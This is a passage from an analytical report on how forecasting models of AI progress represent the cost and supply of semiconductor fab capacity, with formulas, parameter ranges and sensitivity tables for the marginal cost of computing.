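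The starting stock explains part of this. *GATE* divides estimates of the world's total computing power by about ten, because AI can't use all of it. With a stock of 10^29, the average cost is 3.9 times the H100 price, but the stock grows by only 24% in the first year. Using the H100 price may also count scarcity twice, because it is a market price from a period of rapid expansion and already includes whatever premium buyers paid for scarce chips.

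*GATE*'s cost curve is also much steeper than the evidence on chip supply suggests. At the default settings, doubling additions from 50% to 100% of a fixed stock raises the marginal cost 3.4-fold. With a supply elasticity of 2, the value assumed earlier for fabs, it would rise only 1.41-fold. Some extra steepness could be justified because *GATE*'s adjustment cost also covers data centres and the rest of the chip supply chain.

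The paper's explanation of the timescale doesn't match its equation. For a case with *a* equal to 1, χ equal to 2 and yearly spending equal to the value of the stock, the explanation puts the loss to adjustment costs at around 70%, but the equation gives 27%. Anyone choosing a value for *a* from the explanation would therefore misjudge its effect.

Another difficulty is that *GATE* counts more than resource cost. Its imaginary planner maximises the value of people's consumption over time, so the planner should count only resource cost. But the model's starting price is what buyers pay Nvidia, which for the B200 was seven to nine times the estimated resource cost. The model also treats the whole adjustment-cost premium as lost resources, though part of any real premium is profit for toolmakers and chipmakers.

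### Models that forecast dates or capacity

Several other models forecast AI progress without calculating what computing costs the economy. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment in training, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and an estimate of how much computing is needed. In its simplest form, this approach calculates the available computing by multiplying dollars spent by FLOP per dollar, so the number of fabs doesn't affect the result.

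The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Its forecast for coding is about three to five years later than that of the group's earlier model, AI 2027. The main reason it gives, which is unrelated to chip prices, is that AI will speed up AI research less before coding is fully automated. Jurkovic and Lifland left increases in training compute out of the AI 2027 takeoff simulation for lack of time, so it can't be used to study the cost of more fabs.

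*AI Economy Timelines*, an unsigned modelling project, comes closer to representing capacity. It estimates how much AI computing the world can supply in a year, then how much of that goes to the largest training run. The table shows the projected sizes of that run.

| Scenario | FLOP in 2040 | Yearly growth from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful investment, race to train | 9.4 × 10^29 | 48.1% |
| Base case | 6.9 × 10^28 | 27.6% |
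| Chip bottleneck, most computing runs existing models | 7.8 × 10^27 | 14.1% |

The fast scenario ends with a training run 120 times as large as the slow scenario's. Chip supply doesn't account for all of that difference, because the scenarios also change the share of computing used for training. Isolating the effect of chip supply would require holding that share fixed.

### Three ways to model the supply of computing

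The choice between a falling price, an adjustment cost and an explicit fab sector matters most when demand changes suddenly. A fab sector needs at least two more relationships:

yearly change in W = F ÷ κ − δ × W

computing made in a year ≤ s × W × c

W is the number of wafers that fabs can process in a year, and F is the cost of the fabs that open during the year, most of which companies committed to several years earlier. κ (kappa) is the capital needed for each wafer of yearly capacity, and δ is now the share of fab capacity lost each year. AI chips use a share s of the wafers, and each wafer carries computing power c. The model then needs separate costs for memory, packaging and the rest of the system.

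Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on 100 units of computing, at $1 billion each, and then triple their spending to $300 billion with no change in technology. The adjustment-cost row uses an elasticity of 2, and the fab-sector row limits output from existing fabs to 120 units.

| Modelling choice | Units bought in the first year | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Falling price only | 300 | $1.00 billion |
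| Price with an adjustment cost | 208 | $1.44 billion |
| Explicit fab sector | 120 | $2.50 billion |

In a model where the price of computing power simply falls over time, supply meets any increase in demand immediately and in full. This is adequate for modeling one company whose orders are too small to affect the market, or an economy that keeps growing at the pace that produced the price trend, but it can't represent a shortage. Davidson's model limits how fast spending can grow, which prevents an instant boom, but scarcity still never raises the price.

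An adjustment cost makes rapid expansion more expensive, so a model can represent a planner's choice between expanding now and expanding gradually with only a couple of extra parameters. In *GATE* the premium also stays constant if the stock grows at a steady rate, which is convenient for long simulations. However, an adjustment cost implies that buyers can always get more computing immediately by paying more, when in reality no payment can produce a finished fab within a year. The formula also represents a shortage of fabs and a shortage of electricity in the same way.

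In the version with a fab sector, the price stays high until new capacity opens. If fabs for another 180 units start production in the fourth year, the price returns to $1 billion. If demand has collapsed by then, the fabs are partly idle. Only this version can represent idle fabs, a subsidy for fab construction, or the loss of a large plant. It also separates a rise in capital per wafer, κ, from a rise in computing power per wafer, c, while the other two versions combine them in a single price.

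To include a fab sector in a model, the modeller has to specify construction times, the competing demand for wafers and companies' expectations several years ahead. There is little public data on most of these, and a model with a poorly calibrated fab sector could be less accurate than one that uses a simple price trend.

### When leaving out fabs causes errors

Modellers have good reasons to leave fabs out. *GATE* simplifies several parts of the economy to keep the model solvable. Chip prices also already include the cost of logic fab capital, which is only about 1% of an AI processor's selling price. However, *GATE* acknowledges that the adjustment cost may not fully capture limits on advanced chip manufacturing.

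The small share is a weaker argument when a model measures resource cost, because all chipmaking capital may account for over a third of that cost. The cost of chipmaking capacity should therefore matter much more to *GATE*'s planner than to a company buying processors from Nvidia.

Fab capital can be 1% of an AI processor's price and still limit the number of processors when fabs are full. Every processor needs logic chips, and more memory or packaging can't replace them.

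At recent growth rates, AI chips would need as many wafers as all of 2025's advanced output within about three years. SEMI (2025) forecast that advanced chipmaking capacity would grow by 69% through 2028, or about 14% a year from the end of 2024. That expansion would delay the point at which AI chips need all advanced output by only about six months to a year, to 2028 or 2029. The forecast predates TSMC's larger 2026 budget, so that point may come somewhat later.

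From then on, the number of AI wafers could grow only as fast as capacity. If capacity grew by 14% a year and computing power per wafer by 30%, yearly production of AI computing power would grow 1.48-fold a year. In a model that extended the recent 2.5-fold annual growth, yearly production would rise 98-fold over five years, compared with 7-fold under the wafer limit. *GATE* caps the computing stock, but the cap is based on how much heat the Earth could safely shed and is ten orders of magnitude above the model's starting stock.

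Foundries would respond to such a shortage by building more fabs, so the 7-fold figure is not a forecast. But C. C. Wei's estimates imply that a new fab takes three to five years from the start of construction to reach full output, roughly twice as long as the construction times behind *GATE*'s default. A model that covers only the next two years can treat most fab capacity as fixed, and one that covers several decades can assume that capacity eventually catches up with demand. Omitting fabs causes the largest errors at horizons between these two. The transition in Davidson's median simulation falls in that range. AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in about three years, so a fab begun at the start might not reach full output before the end.

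## Setting the marginal cost of computing capacity in a model

The cost of adding a unit of computing capacity depends on the cost of a wafer, the computing power it yields and the cost of the rest of the system:

C = (ρ × k × g ÷ u + v) ÷ q + h

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ (rho) | Yearly capital charge, the user cost as a share of the fab's price | Per year |
| k | Capital per wafer of yearly capacity | Dollars per wafer a year |
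| g | Expansion premium | None |
| u | Utilisation, the share of capacity in use | None |
| v | Other wafer costs, such as materials, energy, labour and maintenance | Dollars per wafer |
| q | Computing power that reaches customers from each wafer | Petaflop/s per wafer |
| h | Memory, packaging, servers, buildings and power equipment | Dollars per petaflop/s |

The letters k and q had other meanings in the growth models above.

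Multiplying ρ by k gives dollars per wafer, the same unit as v. Dividing by q gives dollars per petaflop/s, the same unit as h. C is therefore the cost of acquiring one petaflop/s of capacity, not the cost of using it for a year.

A model that treats computing as a yearly input needs a capital charge on the finished system as well as on the fab. Epoch AI uses annual rates of 24% for servers and networks and 13% for buildings and other facilities. The fab and the data centre are separate assets that each lose value, so charging for both doesn't count the same capital twice.

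### Price or resource cost

C is a price if its inputs are market prices, and a resource cost if those inputs exclude profits above a normal return. If a modeller adds the resource cost of wafers to the market price of servers, the total is neither a price nor a resource cost.

The broker Bernstein estimates that a rack of 72 Blackwell processors costs $5.9 million, including its share of the building and power equipment, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). That is about $82,000 per processor, well above the $50,000 assumed earlier for an installed accelerator. The processors themselves make up 39% of the total, or $32,000 each. Epoch AI puts the production cost at $6,400 per processor, which leaves Nvidia a gross profit of about $25,600 on each.

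The next table treats each processor as a B200 with 2.25 petaflop/s at 16 bits.

| Cost per petaflop/s | Price | Resource cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | $500 | $400 |
| Memory, packaging and other chip parts | $2,300 | $1,600 |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $11,400 | – |
| Servers, networks, buildings and power equipment | $22,200 | $22,200 |
| Total | $36,400 | $24,200 |

The resource column still includes the profits of companies that make servers, network equipment and generators, so $24,200 is an upper estimate. A modeller who needs only the price can replace the bracket in the formula with the price of a wafer. That price is about $17,000 for the B200's process and reportedly over $30,000 at 2 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*.

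### Low, central and high values

The parameter sets below measure resource cost. "Low" and "high" refer to their effect on C, so the low set has the highest q.

| Parameter | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 15% | 25% | 33% |
| k | $17,000 | $26,700 | $50,000 |
| g | 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| u | 100% | 90% | 70% |
| v | $4,400 | $5,000 | $5,400 |
| q | 47 | 34 | 18 |
| h | $17,000 | $23,800 | $25,400 |
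| **Result: C** | $17,100 | $24,200 | $28,300 |
| **Logic fab capital within C** | $54 | $251 | $2,620 |
| **Share of C** | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9% |

All three values of k are for 5 nm, because the B200's process belongs to that family. The capital cost and the computing power have to come from the same node. Combining the cost of a 2 nm fab with the output of a B200 wafer would raise k by about 75% without counting the extra transistors that the money buys.

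The low value of k is close to CSET's $16,746. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) provides a rough check. TSMC announced about $17 billion for three phases of a Taiwanese fab with a capacity of over 80,000 wafers a month, which is at most about $17,700 per wafer of yearly capacity. The CSET and TSMC figures both predate much of the inflation of the early 2020s. The central value of k comes from Creative Strategies.

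The high value, $50,000, is for TSMC's first Arizona fab, at $12 billion for 20,000 wafers a month. Patel and Ahmad point out that the Arizona figure covers all spending from 2021 to 2029, while the Taiwanese figure covers only the initial build. Some of the gap between $17,000 and $50,000 therefore comes from differences in what the companies counted.

The low value of ρ assumes tools that last ten years, the central value suits a new fab, and the high value is the yearly return a company might want before building under uncertain demand. CSET also used a rate of about 25%, which it called depreciation. Jones objects that, under its accounting schedules, TSMC writes off less than 20% a year of even new 5 nm capacity when equipment and facilities are combined. That is correct for accounting depreciation, but adding a 9.5% return to the illustrative fab's 17% accounting charge gives nearly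 27%, so 25% remains reasonable.

The central premium of 1.15 follows from the 52% rise in TSMC's budget for 2026. With a supply elasticity of 2, that budget buys 32% more capacity at a 15% higher price. The high value assumes that additions double and the elasticity is 1. If k comes from a quote received during a boom, k already includes some of the premium, so g should be closer to 1.

The values for u are assumptions. Leading-edge lines are busy now, but a fab built today will also have to operate through later slumps. The values for v multiply a wafer price of $17,000 by TSMC's running costs as a share of revenue, which have ranged from 26% to 32% in recent years. They slightly overstate the resource cost because they include research.

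The value of q comes from Epoch AI's method, which calculates the number of wafers needed by dividing the number of processors by the chips per wafer, the chip yield and the packaging yield. A wafer with 38 good chips makes 19 B200s, of which about 15 work after packaging, for a total of 34 petaflop/s. The earlier figure of 54 petaflop/s assumed 48 good chips and no packaging failures. The low and high values come from Epoch AI's ranges of 40% to 70% for the chip yield and 65% to 95% for the packaging yield.

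The central value of h makes no allowance for profits on servers, networks and buildings. The low value assumes that 30% of their price is profit above a normal return. The high value excludes only Nvidia's gross profit, which Bernstein estimates at 29% of the whole system.

Logic fab capital per petaflop/s varies almost 50-fold between the low and high sets, but C varies only 1.7-fold. About three-quarters of the difference in C comes from h. The high set is an unlikely combination, since fabs don't stand 30% idle while the industry doubles its orders. However, a company could pay boom prices for a fab and then run it below capacity in the slump that follows.

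Toolmakers' data provide a check on these shares. Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition tools, estimates that each extra $100 billion of data-centre investment needs roughly $8 billion of fab equipment, according to AlphaStreet. Patel and Ahmad put equipment at about 80% of a new fab's cost, so $8 billion of equipment implies $10 billion of fabs. If data-centre investment stays $100 billion a year higher, a 25% annual charge on those fabs is $2.5 billion, or 2.5% of the extra investment.

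The central set, together with the earlier estimates for memory and packaging, gives about $2,000 of chipmaking capital per processor, or 2.4% of the $82,000 price. The close match is partly luck. Bernstein estimates that toolmakers receive only 3% to 4% of data-centre spending, which would imply a capital share of about 1%.

### Which parameters matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one parameter at a time from its central value to its low and high values. The middle column covers only the processor, whose resource cost is about $2,000 per petaflop/s. The last column covers the installed system.

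| Parameter changed | Change in processor cost | Change in C |
|---|---|---|
| q (47 or 18) | −6% to +18% | −0.5% to +1.5% |
| k ($17,000 or $50,000) | −5% to +11% | −0.4% to +0.9% |
| g (1 or 2) | −2% to +9% | −0.1% to +0.8% |
| ρ (15% or 33%) | −5% to +4% | −0.4% to +0.3% |
| u (100% or 70%) | −1% to +4% | −0.1% to +0.3% |

Computing power per wafer has the largest effect because it divides the other wafer costs as well as the capital cost. The table understates its importance because a failed package also destroys memory, whose cost is included in h.

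None of the five parameters changes the cost of an installed system by more than 2%, but moving h to its low value changes C by 28%. For a model of AI data centres, better data on servers and buildings would therefore improve the estimate far more than better data on fabs.

Chips that use less power for the same computing capacity need less spending on buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that each gigawatt of server power requires $14 billion of spending apart from the computing hardware, or $14 a watt. Counting only the processor's own power, an H100 needs about 710 watts per petaflop/s and a B200 about 440. The difference saves roughly $3,700 per petaflop/s, about 15 times the central estimate of logic fab capital.

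The lifespan of the hardware matters even more once a model converts C to a yearly cost. In Epoch AI's data-centre model, a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year. This rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. All the logic fab capital behind a one-gigawatt site is a one-time cost of around $240 million, based on Bernstein's costs per rack and per gigawatt.

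### Ten years with the wrong growth rate

A modeller who projects C has to choose a growth rate for k. The well-known Rock's law describes the cost of a whole fab, not k.

Suppose k rises 10% a year and q rises 30%. Fab capital per petaflop/s then falls 15.4% a year (1.10 ÷ 1.30 = 0.846). If k instead rises at Rock's 18.9%, the fall is 8.5% a year (1.189 ÷ 1.30 = 0.915). After ten years, fab capital per petaflop/s is (1.189 ÷ 1.10)^10 ≈ 2.2 times as high in the second case as in the first.

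The table starts from the central values and keeps v constant.

| Per petaflop/s | k grows 10% a year | k grows 18.9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fab capital now | $251 | $251 |
| Fab capital after ten years | $47 | $103 |
| C after ten years, h constant | $23,860 | $23,910 |
| C after ten years, h falling 15.4% a year | $4,540 | $4,590 |

A 118% error in fab capital therefore changes the total by 0.2% if the other costs stay the same, or by 1.2% if they fall as fast as fab capital does. The error is larger in a model of the processor alone, because logic fab capital is about an eighth of the processor's resource cost in the central set. If all parts of the processor get cheaper at the same rate, the wrong growth rate overstates the processor's cost after ten years by about 15%.

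The overstatement is largest when a modeller applies Rock's law to memory and packaging plants too. It then reaches 47%, because capital of all kinds makes up around 40% of the processor's resource cost. Modellers can correct this by converting the cost of a fab into depreciation per wafer and per square centimetre, as Chip History did in its 2003 paper.

The 10% is within the range of the evidence. Patel and Ahmad compare TSMC's first two Arizona fabs and find that spending per unit of wafer capacity was 38% to 55% higher at 3 nm than at 5 nm. Over three years, that is an increase of 11% to 16% a year, somewhat faster than the long-run average. However, the estimate depends on how much the first fab's budget overran.

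The 30% is harder to defend. Nvidia's computing power per wafer rose 37% a year from the V100 to the B200, but only about 7% a year from the H100 to the B200. Flamm's annual figures for Intel, which provide a longer record, show that processing cost per area rose 5% to 8% a year from 2002 to 2012 while the area of a transistor shrank 21% a year, so the cost of a transistor fell 14% to 18% a year. The 15.4% in the example is within that range, although the cost of a transistor is not quite the same as the cost of computing. Flamm also finds the perfectly steady 21% puzzling and suspects that Intel reported a trend instead of measurements.

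### When fab costs become important

Fab capital per unit of computing stops falling when q grows no faster than k. If q rose 7% a year and k rose 10%, fab capital per petaflop/s would increase by about a third in ten years, from $251 to $331. That would be only 1.4% of C if h stayed the same. Slow progress in wafers matters most when the rest of the system is getting much cheaper. If h fell by 15.4% a year, the share would reach about 7%.

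Creative Strategies estimates that the cost of making a billion transistors on a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 at 5 nm to roughly $11 at A16. If each transistor did no more work than before, the wafer part of C would double from $400 to $800. The processor would cost 20% more to make, but the installed system would cost less than 2% more.

The cost of the system can rise quickly between generations. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion and hold up to 3,557 racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is about $13.2 million per rack, including its share of the building, or 2.2 times Bernstein's figure for the current generation. The estimates come from different companies, but if both are right, the price of computing will fall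 only if a Rubin rack provides more than 2.2 times as much computing as a current one.

Fab costs would make up a larger share of processor prices if profit margins were smaller. In the central set, logic fab capital is 1.8% of the price of a $32,000 processor. If competition cut the price to twice the production cost, the share would rise to 4.4%. There is little sign of such price cuts so far. Epoch AI estimates that the H200, an older Nvidia processor, contains $3,480 of components, while IFP, an American think tank, gives online prices of $30,000 to $34,000. Custom chips have lower margins, of around 50%, and Bernstein estimates that using them reduces the cost of the whole data centre by 19%. That saving would raise the fab's share of the data centre's cost by less than a quarter.

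If the industry expands faster than its suppliers can support, a limit on quantity represents the shortage better than a higher price of fabs. For a higher price of fabs alone to raise C by 10%, g would have to be about 12. With an elasticity of 2, that would require the industry to order fabs about 150 times as fast as normal, and it would run out of machines and builders long before that.

This limit appears to apply already. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that a Broadcom executive described TSMC as hitting its production limits, and that C. C. Wei named wafer supply rather than electricity as the bottleneck. TSMC is responding by bringing 2 nm into production at five facilities within a year, a scale Tom's Hardware calls unprecedented.

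When wafers are scarce, the cost of making a wafer is a poor guide to the value of an extra one. Nvidia pays TSMC $17,000 for a wafer of B200s and earns about $380,000 of gross profit from it. If Nvidia could get the memory and packaging, and sell the extra processors at the same price, it would gain by paying many times the normal price for another wafer. A model that uses C as the price during such a shortage would greatly understate what computing is worth to buyers.

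The scarce component also changes. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used 98% to 99% of the supply of CoWoS packaging in the winter of 2024–25, but only 83% to 86% later in 2025, as TSMC added capacity and memory became scarcer. A single premium on logic fabs would have missed both shortages. A more complete model would give memory and packaging their own values of k, g and u instead of including them in h.

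Memory should get this treatment first, because capital per unit of memory can rise even if memory fabs cost no more per wafer. In the interview *GLAM [sic] Research at Bernstein Conference* (2025), Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, says that high-bandwidth memory now needs about three times as many wafers per bit as it did five years earlier.

### How automation could change k

Automation could lower k by reducing the cost of buildings or tools. If tools are 80% of a fab's cost, the new k as a share of the old one is:

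0.2 × relative building cost + 0.8 × relative tool cost

Halving the cost of construction would lower k by only 10%. A 25% fall in the cost of tools would lower it by 20%, and both together would lower it by 30%. Robots that speed up construction would therefore lower k less than automated design and assembly of the tools, although a shorter construction time would also reduce g.

Companies have reported only small savings so far. Lam's maintenance robots could save $100 million in a fab with 100,000 wafer starts, according to a summary of Archer's interview. If those are monthly wafer starts and annual savings, the robots would save $83 per wafer, about 0.6% of the central wafer cost. Most of that would reduce v instead of k. The 1% to 2% productivity gain that Wei attributes to AI in TSMC's fabs lowers k, because the same tools process more wafers.

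Process development is a fixed cost that doesn't rise when a foundry makes one more wafer, so making development cheaper leaves k almost unchanged. Cheaper development could still change C by producing better nodes sooner or raising yields faster. Raising the chip yield from 60% to 70% would increase q by 17%, equivalent to a 14% cut in all wafer costs.

Faster development also makes existing fabs obsolete sooner. Suppose automation lowers k by 30%, but a fab now loses 26% of its value in the first year instead of 15%. With a 10% required return, ρ rises from 25% to 36%, which cancels the saving. A model in which AI speeds up chip research should therefore raise ρ when it lowers k.

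Toolmakers may also keep the savings. ASML, for example, could automate the assembly of its EUV machines and still charge the same price. The resource cost of capacity would fall but the price would not, so the two versions of k would need different growth rates.

New transistor designs will keep raising k. Archer expects Lam's potential sales per wafer to double by the time chipmakers adopt stacked transistors, the generation after gate-all-around, but doesn't expect total equipment spending to double by then.

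The direction of k over a decade is thus uncertain, and assuming a fixed trend can produce a larger error than Rock's law does. Suppose k rises 10% a year for five years, and then automation makes it fall 10% a year for another five. It ends at 95% of its starting value, while a model with permanent 10% growth puts it at 259%, which is 2.7 times the actual value. A model with constant k would be nearly right in the tenth year but 38% too low in the fifth, when companies would be deciding which fabs to build for the second half of the decade.
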